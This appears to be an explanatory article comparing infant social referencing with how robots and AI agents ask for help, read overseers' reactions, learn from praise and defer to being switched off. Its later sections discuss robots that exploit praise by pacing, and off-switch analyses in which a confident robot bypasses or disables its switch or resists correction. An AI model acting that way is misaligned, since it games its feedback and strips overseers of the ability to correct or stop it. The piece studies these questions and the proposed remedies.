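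Ren and colleagues tested their method on a real robot arm that sorted toy food, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% when it could not ask for help. It asked at 58% of steps, while a simpler method with the same success rate asked at 72%. Across their experiments, they report that their method reduced human help by 10 to 24%.

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people answer correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever step it selects. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the second assumption. Their robot predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, and a vision-language model chooses the one that fits the instruction. If several outcomes pass the threshold, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to correct its movements. Yuan and colleagues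 report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier uncalibrated methods, in which the model sometimes chose a faulty movement when it should have rejected them all.

*INSIGHT* (2025) found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline for robots that must make a long series of small movements. A network trained on how the robot's uncertainty changed over time was better at recognising when the robot needed help.

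*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative measurements. A simulated robot arm learned to predict how far its intended movement would be from an expert's, and asked for help when the predicted gap was too large. To set the threshold for asking, Liu and colleagues ran the robot on practice tasks with many possible thresholds and counted failed tasks, not errors at single steps. With a 20% limit on the failure rate and 100 practice tasks, a single threshold would qualify at the usual 5% significance level if the robot failed at most 13 times, because a robot whose true failure rate was 20% would seldom fail so few times. Testing many thresholds at once requires a stricter standard. Liu and colleagues chose the qualifying threshold that led to the fewest requests.

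They also compared different ways of deciding when to ask:

| How the robot decided when to ask | Tasks completed | Decisions passed to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| Camera image unlike stored examples | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| Its own action probabilities widely spread | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| Large predicted gap from the expert | 72.0% | 49.0% |

For the same number of requests, the learned estimate gained 9.2 percentage points over never asking, while random requests gained 2.7, so most of the benefit came from choosing when to ask. The trigger based on unfamiliar images did worst of the three that used any information, which suggests that whether a scene looks new is a poor guide to whether a robot can handle it. The saving in supervision is less impressive, because the robot passed half its decisions to the expert and still failed at more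 than a quarter of its tasks. The expert was itself a trained program and, unlike a person, could answer thousands of requests without tiring.

Liu and colleagues' robot asked less often and succeeded more when it stored the expert's answers for later use. However, the new memories also changed its uncertainty scores, so after each round the researchers had to use fresh tasks to recalibrate the threshold for asking. An agent that learns from its overseer will likewise need repeated recalibration.

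### Where the estimate is least reliable

In all these methods, an agent learns to estimate its own ignorance from situations it has already met, so the estimate is least reliable in the most unusual situations, where the agent often most needs help. Similarly, infants who have just started walking often fail to recognise a risky drop.

Hoque and colleagues trust their risk function only near the states that the robot trained on, so they have the robot ask for help in any sufficiently unfamiliar state, however low the estimated risk. That is a sensible default, but the novelty score also comes from trained models. It measures how much they disagree, and they may agree even about a situation unlike any in their data.

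Calibration does not remove the weakness either, because it guarantees only an average success rate over cases like those in the calibration set. Suppose that 5% of the cases a robot meets are highly unusual and that it gets all of them wrong. If it gets 89.5% of the others right, it succeeds in 85% of all cases, which meets its target. If it then moves to a building where half the cases are unusual, its success rate falls to about 45% without any warning from the threshold.

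The averages also weight all failures equally. Ren, Hoque, Liu and their colleagues all measure whether the robot completed its task, so a fire in the microwave counts the same as a misplaced block. An engineer could use a lower threshold whenever one of the options might be irreversible. With a threshold of 0.05, the overconfident robot in the microwave example would have asked, but it would also have asked about many harmless choices. Theorists have proved results about how many queries an agent needs to stay safe.

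More capable models are not necessarily better at recognising what they do not know. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a language model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined, as a share of all the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra had the higher rate even though it answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2.

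If a model knew 70 of 100 answers, a rate of 59% would mean that it answered about 18 of the other 30 questions wrongly and admitted it didn't know about 12. Some developers have reduced such guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026) attributes the Google model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations, the firm's term for these guesses. But a model could reach 0% by declining every question, so a low rate means little without a measure of how much the model knows.

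Declining a factual question is easier for a model than stopping before a dangerous action, because the question prompts the model to check whether it can answer correctly. When a robot reaches a ledge, there may be nothing to prompt a similar check.

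## Reading an expression as a judgement about an object

An agent that consults its overseer still has to work out what the overseer's reaction is about. Suppose a kitchen robot reaches for a pan and the person beside it looks frightened. If the person is frightened because the pan is hot, the robot should leave it alone. If the robot is moving too fast, it should reach for the pan more slowly. If the person is just nervous around robots, the expression contains no information about the pan.

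Frith (2008) notes in *Social cognition* that all the signals used in social referencing are ambiguous in this way. Systems that convert facial expressions directly into rewards do not account for this ambiguity.

### How infants find the referent

Infants mostly solve the problem by checking where the adult is looking. Moses, Baldwin and colleagues (2001), in *Evidence for referential understanding in the emotions domain*, tested this at 12 and 18 months. In one study, 48 infants had a striking new object nearby when an adult suddenly expressed an emotion. They linked the outburst to the object only if the adult gave some sign of referring to it. In a second study, 32 infants checked the adult's cues to find the target of an outburst when it was unclear. The cues would have made no difference if infants had merely caught the adult's mood or associated the outburst with whatever was in front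 of them.

Vaillant-Molina and Bahrick describe a similar result from Flom and Johnson. Twelve-month-olds preferred to look at a toy that an adult had reacted to happily, even a day later, but only if the adult had looked at the toy while reacting.

Other evidence suggests that the ability appears later. In *An Examination of Referential and Affect Specificity with Five Emotions in Infancy* (2013), infants watched an actress on television react to one of two objects, and then had 30 seconds with both. Infants of 16 to 18 months treated the two objects differently after the actress showed anger, fear, surprise or happiness, but infants of 12 to 14 months did not. With only 20 infants in each age group, the study could easily have missed a modest ability in the younger ones, and a televised gaze is probably harder to follow than a live one. One-year-olds can probably tell which object an adult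 is reacting to when the adult is in the room and the cues are strong, but not reliably in other conditions.

A simpler response appears much earlier. Hoehl, Wiese and Striano (2008), in *Young Infants' Neural Processing of Objects Is Affected by Eye Gaze Direction*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 3-month-olds. Each infant saw a fearful or neutral face looking at an unfamiliar object for 1.5 seconds, then the object alone. About half a second later, a brain wave associated with attention was larger if the face had been fearful (−9.6 against −2.7 microvolts, over the right side of the head). The difference disappeared when the face had looked away from the object or when a different object followed.

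These results are fragile. Each of the three experiments had 15 infants, and the researchers excluded another 58, mostly because of fussiness or too few usable recordings. The effect appeared only on the right side, and the direct comparison between the experiments barely reached significance. Hoehl and colleagues also accept that the infants may not have understood that the fear was about anything. The fearful face may have aroused them, and they may have associated the arousal with the object the face was looking at. An engineer could build that mechanism into a machine that has no understanding of other people.

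Infants also seem to recognise when they need to check what an adult means. Vaish, Demir and Baldwin, in *Thirteen- and 18-month-old infants recognize when they need referential information*, had an adult name an object while either one or two objects were present. The infants looked at the adult more when there were two objects, but only when the adult named one. The experiment used words instead of emotions, but the infants faced the same difficulty as Ren and colleagues' robot when it asked which bowl a person meant. An agent may therefore need to ask both which object the overseer is worried about and whether that object is safe.

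A person's gaze shows which object they are reacting to, but not whether the emotion reflects the object or the person. By 12 months, infants use expressions to predict what people will do. Phillips, Wellman and Spelke (2002) showed infants an actor who looked with pleasure at one of two objects. Twelve-month-olds, but not 8-month-olds, recognised that the actor was likely to grasp that object.

Infants take longer to understand that someone else's reaction may be peculiar to that person. According to Frith, 14-month-olds behave as if an expression gives information only about the object, while 18-month-olds also consider that it may reflect the person. In one experiment with two foods, 14-month-olds offered an adult the food they liked, whatever the adult's earlier reactions, but 18-month-olds offered the food the adult had enjoyed. An agent that interpreted expressions as 14-month-olds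 do would learn from an overseer with a spider phobia that all spiders are dangerous. Anger is also hard to interpret, because it may be a threat of punishment rather than a warning about the object.

### Face and voice

Most experiments on the visual cliff used silent faces, but infants seem to respond more strongly to voices. In 1996, Mumme, Fernald and Herrera presented 12-month-olds with a new toy and either their mother's facial expression or her tone of voice. A fearful voice made infants keep further from the toy, while a fearful face alone had little effect. Nimphy and colleagues used only the face condition in their review. In the text, they count the study among those in which infants avoided the toy more, but their summary table lists no effect.

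Vaish and Striano compared the same signals on the visual cliff in *Is visual reference necessary?* (2004), using only positive expressions. Twelve-month-olds crossed faster when they heard their mother's voice, with or without seeing her face, than when they saw only her face. They looked at her more when they could both see and hear her than when they could only hear her. Vaish and Striano concluded that the voice is the more powerful signal. But a cheerful voice from the far side may mainly invite the infants to come, so they may have learned little about the glass.

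A vocal warning reaches an infant who is looking elsewhere, as many infants are when they arrive at an edge. However, it does not indicate which object is dangerous. This does not matter on the cliff, where there is only one hazard, but a cry of alarm in a crowded kitchen could refer to almost anything.

Timing can sometimes replace gaze as the cue to which object an expression is about. In Vaillant-Molina and Bahrick's films for 5½-month-olds, only one toy was on screen at a time, and the actress reacted each time it moved, five times in every 30-second clip. The infants could have linked her emotion to the toy because the two kept occurring together. Those who had heard her later showed a modest preference for the toy she had reacted to happily, giving it 62% of their touches. A robot could learn from timing in the same way, but only if one thing happens at a time.

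### Robots that store a value for each object

Engineers have built robots that connect an expression to an object and remember the connection. In 2005, Thomaz, Berlin and Breazeal described a model of social referencing for Leonardo, a furry robot with an expressive face. The model has three parts, which they call emotional empathy, shared attention and affective memory.

The robot Leonardo learns to read expressions through imitation. It associates the expressions it sees on a person with its own facial poses, and each pose with an emotional state in its software. When it later sees a frightened face, it can call up the matching state. Its shared-attention system uses cues such as the person's head direction to identify the object they are both attending to. Affective memory then attaches the emotional state to that object, which affects whether Leonardo later approaches or avoids it. In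 demonstrations, a person reacted to unfamiliar toys and Leonardo adopted the person's attitude to them.

Boucenna, Gaussier and Hafemeister (2014) tried to build as little social knowledge into their robot as possible. The robot head learned expressions through a game in which it made a face and a person copied it. A neural network associated the camera image with the expression the robot was making. Once the robot had learned to recognise expressions, it could associate a person's emotion with an object, and its arm would then reach for the object or avoid it. The researchers argue that the robot does not need to recognise the person as an agent, as long as the person responds to it emotionally. Nagai and colleagues had trained a robot in 2006 to follow a gaze, also by association, using an experimenter who held up objects and looked at them.

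In all these systems, a mistake about which object an expression refers to changes the value of the wrong object. Suppose a robot gives each object a value that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards −1 whenever the robot links a fearful expression to it. A person reacts fearfully to a hot pan ten times, and the robot links eight of these reactions to the pan and two to a nearby mug. The pan's value correctly falls almost to −1, but the mug's falls to −0.75, although nobody feared it. Such errors are hardest to correct for objects that people ignore, because no smiles raise their value again.

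These robots show that engineers can build the whole sequence, from reading a person's expression to storing a value for an object. But the demonstrations used a few harmless objects and a cooperative person at close range, and the researchers did not measure whether the robots made fewer dangerous mistakes. The robots' learning is closer to the association between arousal and object that Hoehl and colleagues propose for 3-month-olds than to the understanding that Moses and colleagues attribute to 12-month-olds.

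### Learning from reactions that nobody intended as lessons

The people in these demonstrations reacted deliberately so that the robot could learn from them. An agent that could also learn from unintended reactions would get far more feedback without extra effort from the overseer. It would have to use the person's facial expressions or brain activity to predict what they thought of its behaviour.

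One approach builds on TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. A person watches an agent and gives positive or negative feedback, usually with a button. The agent learns a function H(s, a) that predicts the feedback for action a in state s, and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. Because people take time to react, TAMER spreads each signal over several recent actions. If an agent acts five times a second and the person responds between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds late, about three actions could have caused the response.

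*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2020, tested whether a camera could replace the button. In the experiment, 561 people trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. A neural network then learned to predict from their faces whether they were giving positive or negative feedback. Its predictions were more accurate when the experimenters had told people to use facial expressions, and when people were competing. In a simulation, an agent could learn from the predicted feedback alone. However, the fact that instructions helped suggests that some of the readable expressions were posed for the camera. An overseer who is not trying to communicate would probably be harder to read.

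Cui and colleagues used unprompted reactions in EMPATHIC, also published in 2020. Participants watched a simulated taxi that drove imperfectly, and a network learned to relate their facial reactions to the rewards the taxi was earning. The trained network could rank events in the task from recorded reactions, improve the taxi's driving using live ones, and evaluate a robot arm's movements in a different task. The transfer to the robot arm is the most impressive result, because it suggests that the network learned something about faces in general. Ranking a few events is less demanding, since with three kinds of event a random guess gets the whole order right one time in six.

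Brain signals can show a person's judgement without a visible expression. When people notice an error, electrodes on the scalp can detect a characteristic change in voltage, called an error-related potential, within about half a second. In 2017, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used this signal to let a person correct a robot that was sorting objects. The person only had to watch and judge, and the robot switched its choice when the system detected an error signal. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used such signals to train a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles. The arm performed about as well as one trained with a detailed reward function written by engineers.

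Accuracy figures for such detectors can mislead when errors are rare. If a robot makes a mistake in 10 of 100 actions, a detector that never reports an error is right 90% of the time. A useful detector that catches 80% of mistakes and raises a false alarm on 20% of correct actions would flag 8 mistakes and 18 correct actions, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be right. That could be acceptable if each alarm only made the robot pause and ask, but the robot would learn badly if it treated every alarm as proof of a mistake.

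Even a perfect reading of someone's emotion would not be enough to tell what they value, because emotions depend on beliefs as well as values. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, give the example of a racing heart, which a person may experience as attraction or as the effect of exercise. They argue that nobody can infer a person's values from behaviour without knowing the person's beliefs. An overseer who thinks a metal bowl is plastic will look calm while a robot puts it in the microwave. Sennesh and Ramstead propose that AI systems should model how people's emotions arise, but their model so far describes how simple animals such as roundworms navigate, and they have not tested it on human expressions.

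### Why praise is not a reward

Suppose an agent has correctly linked a smile to the action it just took. The simplest way to use the smile is as a reward, so that the agent tries to collect as many smiles as it can. This goes wrong because people usually give praise to show which action they want, without considering whether an agent could earn more praise by doing something else.

Advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, describes this kind of judgement better. It is the difference between two expected totals:

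A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is the total it expects if it follows its usual policy from state s onward. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the agent would normally do, and negative if it is worse.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a cup to a table, but often stops partway. It has a 40% chance of delivering the cup from three steps away, 60% from two steps and 80% from one step, so the values of those positions are 4, 6 and 8 points. A step forward from three steps away has an advantage of 6 − 4 = 2, as do the other two steps to the table. A step back from two steps away has an advantage of 4 − 6 = −2.

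Suppose a trainer says "good" after every step forward, which the robot counts as 2 points, and says nothing when it steps back. If the robot walks straight to the table, it earns 6 points and the task ends. If it instead alternates between stepping forward and back for 20 steps, it earns 20 points. A robot that maximises praise will keep pacing and never deliver the cup. Even if the trainer scolds it for each step back, and each scolding counts as minus 1 point, it still earns 10 points by pacing, which is more than the 6 it would earn by walking straight to the table.

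| What the trainer signals | Walking to the table | Pacing for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for steps forward, silence for steps back | 6 | 20 |
| Praise for steps forward, scolding at half strength for steps back | 6 | 10 |
| The exact advantage of each step | 6 | 0 |

Exact advantages remove the incentive to pace back and forth because the advantage of each step back cancels that of the step forward. More generally, if actions have predictable results and the values stay fixed, the advantages along any route that returns to its start add up to the task reward earned on the way, which is zero here. Similarly, in Sennesh and Ramstead's model, the worm is guided by whether the concentration of an attractive substance is rising or falling, so the gains and losses around a closed loop cancel if the environment doesn't change. Human praise need not cancel in this way, because people can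 easily praise progress and let a step back pass without comment.

Treating praise as a reward also causes trouble after the agent has learned the task. Once the robot always delivers the cup, each position is worth 10 points, so a step forward has an advantage of zero. A trainer who praises only improvement will then stop saying "good". If the robot counts praise as reward, it will treat the silence as evidence that walking to the table has become worthless.

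In 2017, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found that people do adjust their feedback in this way. Whether they approved of an action depended partly on how the learner was currently behaving, as it should if they were judging advantage. The researchers therefore designed COACH, a method that uses feedback as an estimate of advantage. After each signal, it changes the agent's policy by

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

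where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, f for the feedback and α for the size of the adjustment. The last term is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely in state s. Praise therefore makes the same action more likely in that state, scolding makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The robot with the cup would learn to step forward from each position, and its stepping back would never become more likely, because nobody praised it. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a physical robot several behaviours.

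TAMER avoids the loop differently, by choosing the action with the highest predicted feedback and ignoring any later feedback. Since the trainer praises only steps forward, the robot walks to the table. This works only if the trainer considers the long-term consequences of each action, because the agent relies on the trainer to judge them.

In *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho and colleagues compared two explanations of how people teach with rewards and punishments. The first is that people use them to reinforce behaviour, and so should avoid giving feedback that a reward-seeking learner could exploit. The second is that people use them to communicate which behaviour they want, and expect the learner to interpret the message. Across three sets of experiments, people showed a strong bias towards communication. An agent that maximises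 people's praise is therefore using it in a way they did not intend.

The evidence from communication is clearest for deliberate feedback. Frith distinguishes signals that people send on purpose from involuntary reactions. An involuntary wince can still be informative, but an agent has less reason to assume that the person meant it to indicate the right action.

Whether a robot treats an expression as reward or as information matters most near an irreversible error. Suppose an overseer looks alarmed as a robot approaches a ledge, and the robot scores the expression as −2. If it expects praise worth 2 for each of three steps on the other side, stepping off appears to earn 4 points overall. The overseer's expression can't intensify enough to match the harm. If the robot instead treats the alarm as information that this step is worse than the alternatives, it will step back regardless of the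 praise it expects later.

Advantage applies only to one action in one state, so a robot that learns not to step forward at one point on the ledge may still try to cross it somewhere else, or push a trolley over it. If the robot attaches the alarm to the ledge itself, as an infant can through social referencing, it has a reason to avoid all three actions.

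## How much weight the overseer's signal should get

A robot that has correctly linked its overseer's alarm to a ledge must still decide how much weight to give the alarm. It can do no better than the overseer if it always obeys, but it gains nothing from having an overseer if it never does. Infants face the same problem at the top of a slope when their mother urges one action and what they see suggests another.

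### Advice at the edge of a slope

Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues tested 24 infants aged 18 months on a carpeted walkway whose middle section tilted in steps of 2 degrees. They first found each infant's borderline slope, the steepest one it could walk down on at least two tries out of three. These slopes ranged from 12 to 40 degrees, so a slope that was easy for one infant was impossible for another. Each mother then sat near the bottom. On some trials she coaxed her infant to walk down, and on others she tried to discourage the infant. She could use her face, voice and hands freely, but had to ignore how steep the slope was. An experimenter walked beside the infants and caught those who fell.

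At the borderline slope, infants tried to walk on 74% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and 27% when their mothers discouraged them. The advice made little difference on safe slopes, where infants walked on about 91% of trials, or on risky ones, where they walked on about 12%. None of the 24 infants followed their mother's advice at every slope, and four ignored it throughout.

If the researchers had tested only the shallowest and steepest slopes, they would have concluded that infants don't take advice. An engineer who tests an agent only on obvious cases could likewise wrongly conclude that it doesn't heed warnings. Mothers gave advice whether or not the infant looked at them, so the experiment shows how infants weigh advice but not when they seek it.

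The borderline also moves when an infant's abilities change. Karasik and colleagues describe a later experiment in which 18-month-olds wore shoes with slippery Teflon soles. The infants now followed their mothers' advice on slopes of 0 to 15 degrees, most of which they would normally have walked down whatever their mothers said. The slopes looked the same, but the infants had recognised that their footing was less reliable. A robot that judged familiarity from camera images would not notice a similar loss of grip when its wheels were wet.

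Infants who have just learned to walk are much worse at avoiding slopes they can't manage. *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific* (Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues, 2008) compared 26 experienced crawlers with 25 new walkers, all about 12 months old. The walkers had been walking for little more than a month on average. On a 50-degree slope, which none of the infants could manage, crawlers tried to go down on 2% of trials. Walkers tried on 48% of trials even when their mothers were telling them to stop. The warnings had some effect, since walkers tried 29 percentage points more often when their mothers encouraged them.

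The crawlers made the opposite mistake. On a 4-degree slope that all of them could manage, discouragement reduced their attempts from 98% to 75%. Avoiding a safe slope did them very little harm, while the walkers' mistakes would have injured them if nobody had caught them.

Karasik and colleagues then replaced the slope with a sheer drop, adjustable from 0 to 90 cm. They found the borderline height for each of 30 infants and tested each infant at that height, at 6 cm less ("safe"), at 6 cm more ("risky"), and at 1 and 90 cm.

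| Group | Average borderline drop | Where the mother's advice changed what infants did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 experienced crawlers, 12 months | 12 cm | Safe and borderline drops |
| 10 new walkers, 12 months | 5 cm | Borderline and 90 cm drops |
| 9 experienced walkers, 18 months | 16 cm | Borderline drop only |

New walkers tried to walk over the risky drop on 64% of trials when their mothers discouraged them and 55% when their mothers encouraged them. Each percentage comes from roughly 13 trials, so the difference is about one trial and does not mean that warnings made infants bolder. On a 90 cm drop, which is taller than the infants, discouragement reduced attempts from 45% to 30%.

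Each group had so few infants that the study could easily have missed smaller effects of advice at the other heights. The main pattern is more convincing because the slope experiments had already found it in larger groups.

The new walkers noticed the warnings but gave them too little weight. Infants in all three groups waited almost twice as long at the edge when their mothers discouraged them, including on drops they then went over.

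The 18-month-olds also decided for themselves how to act on encouragement. When their mothers called them down a drop too high to walk over, they often sat and slid or backed down feet first, although no mother suggested it. When their mothers discouraged them, they were more likely to stay where they were. They seem to have taken "come on" as advice about where to go and worked out how to get there from what they knew of their own bodies. An agent could likewise take advice from its overseer about where to go and work out for itself how to get there, when the overseer knows the goal better than the agent does but knows less about how the agent moves.

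### Combining a warning with a belief

The experienced walkers' behaviour is roughly what Bayes' rule recommends. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of safety after "stop" = odds of safety before × P("stop" if safe) / P("stop" if unsafe)

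In a made-up example, a mother says "stop" at 90% of unsafe drops and 10% of safe ones, and says "go" the rest of the time. A "stop" is therefore nine times as likely when the drop is unsafe. If an infant thinks the drop is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, hearing "stop" lowers the odds that it is safe from 1 to 1/9, a probability of 0.10. If the infant is 99% sure that the drop is safe, the odds fall from 99 to 11, a probability of about 0.92.

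| Belief that the drop is safe | After "stop" | After "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.999 |

The mother is equally reliable in every row, but her advice changes the infant's decision only in the middle row. An infant can therefore ignore her advice on easy and impossible slopes and still trust her.

New walkers at a 90 cm drop behave as if they were in the bottom row of the table when they should be in the top row. They may instead put little faith in the warning itself. If they thought a "stop" was only 1.5 times as likely at an unsafe drop as at a safe one, it would lower their belief that the drop is safe only from 0.50 to 0.40. Karasik and colleagues suspect that new walkers miss both the danger and the value of advice. These faults would need different repairs in an artificial agent, because an overconfident agent needs a better estimate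 of how much it doesn't know, while one that discounts its overseer needs evidence that the overseer is usually right.

A small change in belief can change what an agent should do. Suppose crossing safely is worth 1 point and falling loses 20. At 99% confidence that crossing is safe, trying to cross is worth 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 points on average, so the agent should go. After the warning, its confidence is still 11/12, or about 92%, but trying to cross is now worth 11/12 − 20/12 = −0.75 points on average, so it should stay. An agent that obeyed only when a warning persuaded it that the drop was probably unsafe would still try to cross.

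### The off-switch game

An agent can use Bayes' rule to decide how to use advice it has already received. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an earlier choice: whether a robot would let a person make the final decision at all. The robot wants only what is good for the person, but does not know how good or bad the action it is considering would be for them. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

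Suppose a robot's action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −2. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so the robot does better to switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits for a person who never makes mistakes, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.5 on average. Waiting is the best choice because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good.

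Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The proof depends on the person's choice being related to the action's value. If the robot believed the off switch went off at random, it would never gain by waiting.

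People do make mistakes, however. Let e be the probability that the person makes the wrong choice, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × (1 − e) × 1 + 0.5 × e × (−2) = 0.5 − 1.5e

Waiting for the overseer's signal is worth more than 0 only if the overseer's error rate, e, is below one third. With a less reliable overseer, the robot would do better to switch itself off. The limit depends on the payoffs. If the bad outcome were −10, acting at once would be worth −4.5 and waiting would be worth 0.5 − 5.5e, so the overseer could be wrong at most one time in 11. An overseer reliable enough to guide a robot handling crockery may therefore not be reliable enough when the robot is handling knives.

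Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the more optimistic assumption that people are less likely to choose wrongly when more is at stake. This is plausible for slips of attention, since people usually take more care over serious decisions. But a person who mistakes a metal bowl for a plastic one will make the same mistake however bad the resulting fire would be. It is safer to assume a constant error rate for irreversible errors caused by ignorance.

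### When a confident agent stops deferring

The robot's reason for waiting weakens as it becomes surer of itself. Suppose it is 99% sure that the action is good, and the payoffs are still +1 and −2:

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
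| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The confident robot does better to bypass a person who is wrong 10% of the time. It would wait only for someone who was wrong less than about 2% of the time.

Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proved a more general result about a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, the robot can serve them better by acting on everything it has learned about their preferences than by always obeying the latest order. As it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only good orders. Eighteen-month-olds likewise ignored their mothers on slopes they could judge for themselves.

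The proof assumes the robot's model of the person is correct. Suppose a woman usually orders tea but sometimes orders coffee after a bad night. A robot that keeps no record of how she slept may decide the coffee order was a slip and bring tea. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out something the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and that robots whose models included irrelevant details obeyed more. An irrelevant detail gives the robot another possible reason for an odd order, so it is slower to dismiss the order as a mistake.

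Critics of the off-switch result focus on this weakness. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Ryan Carey objects that a robot with mistaken assumptions about people's values or rationality can resist correction even inside a framework designed to prevent that. Correction matters most when the robot's assumptions are wrong, but those same assumptions can make the robot, like the new walker at the 90 cm drop, confident that it doesn't need correcting.

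Another objection is that the robot may have other ways to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might disable its switch, find out whether the action is good, and then decide. It may also know things that the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to such cases. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the earlier paper found that private information can lead even a robot that shares the person's goals to resist being switched off. If the robot can feel that a pan is cold and the person cannot, the person's order to stop gives it no useful information about the pan.

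One reply is to make the robot as uncertain as its evidence warrants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person makes mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty about what the person wants. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots with too much uncertainty deferred more and were less useful, and this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions they could choose from.

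Milli and colleagues recommend that designers accept some of this loss. They want robots eventually to decide when to obey, but to err towards obedience while their models are imperfect. They found that a robot using one standard method of estimating preferences obeys a person's first order whenever some possible set of preferences could justify it. If the robot disobeys first orders, it has evidence that its model is missing something and can go back to obeying.

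High stakes are a reason to wait for the overseer as well as a reason to ask. If the bad outcome is −200 instead of −2, the robot that is 99% sure an action is safe should not act at once, because doing so has an expected value of 0.99 − 2.00 = −1.01. It should wait for any overseer who errs less than about a third of the time, provided the robot recognises how bad the outcome could be. An agent that is confident both that a ledge is safe and that a fall would be harmless has no such reason to wait.

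Some researchers avoid relying on the robot's uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* describes a proposal by Nayebi that ranks the robot's goals in a strict order, so that no gain on a lower goal can justify a loss on a higher one. If accepting correction ranks above the task, the robot accepts correction however confident it is about the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a robot that already pursues a person's interests, and that nobody knows how to guarantee this. It offers a method for making an agent accept shutdown whatever its goal. Paul Christiano, whose reply appears in *The Veto Variable*, thinks rewarding deference in training may reliably produce it.

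These methods protect better against overconfidence, but an agent that always accepts correction would also stop when the toddler in the car told it to. That seems acceptable where stopping is safe, as it usually is for a robot at a ledge. But stopping may be dangerous for a car on a motorway, and in such cases the designer must decide in advance whose orders the agent should follow.

### Whom to trust

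Infants begin deciding whose signals to follow before they can talk. In a 2014 study by Tummeltshammer and colleagues, 8-month-olds saw faces look towards boxes where cartoon animals might appear. One face always looked towards the correct box, and another did so a quarter of the time. The infants later searched where the reliable face looked but not where the unreliable one did.

In the object-naming experiment in *I don't know but I know who to ask* (Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise, 2020), 12-month-olds learned mainly from four 25-second demonstrations which of two adults to turn to. *Hold on Tight! Linking Emotions and Actions in the Infant Brain* (2025) says that 12-month-olds are selective about emotional signals too, and use those of the adults who seem most knowledgeable.

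In policy shaping, a method that Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, an agent represents an overseer's reliability with a single number. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains that the method treats feedback as a label that marks an action "right" or "wrong". The consistency parameter C is the probability that a label is correct. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), C = 1 describes a flawless teacher and C = 0.5 one whose labels carry no information. If an action has received d more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the labels alone imply that the probability that it is right is

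C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

The agent multiplies this by the probability it would give the action from its own experience, does the same for the alternatives, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With C = 0.9, a label is nine times as likely to be correct as incorrect. A single "wrong" therefore has the same effect as the mother's "stop". If the agent has two actions and gives one a probability of 0.99, a "wrong" label for that action lowers it to about 0.92. Griffith and colleagues' agent learned better from simulated feedback than agents that did not allow for mistakes in it, and a later study confirmed the method with human trainers.

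The quality of feedback also seems to matter more than the amount. In simulations, *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) varied how often a trainer gave advice and how often that advice was correct. Correctness affected the agent's final performance much more than frequency did. This favours asking a reliable overseer occasionally over asking an unreliable one all the time.

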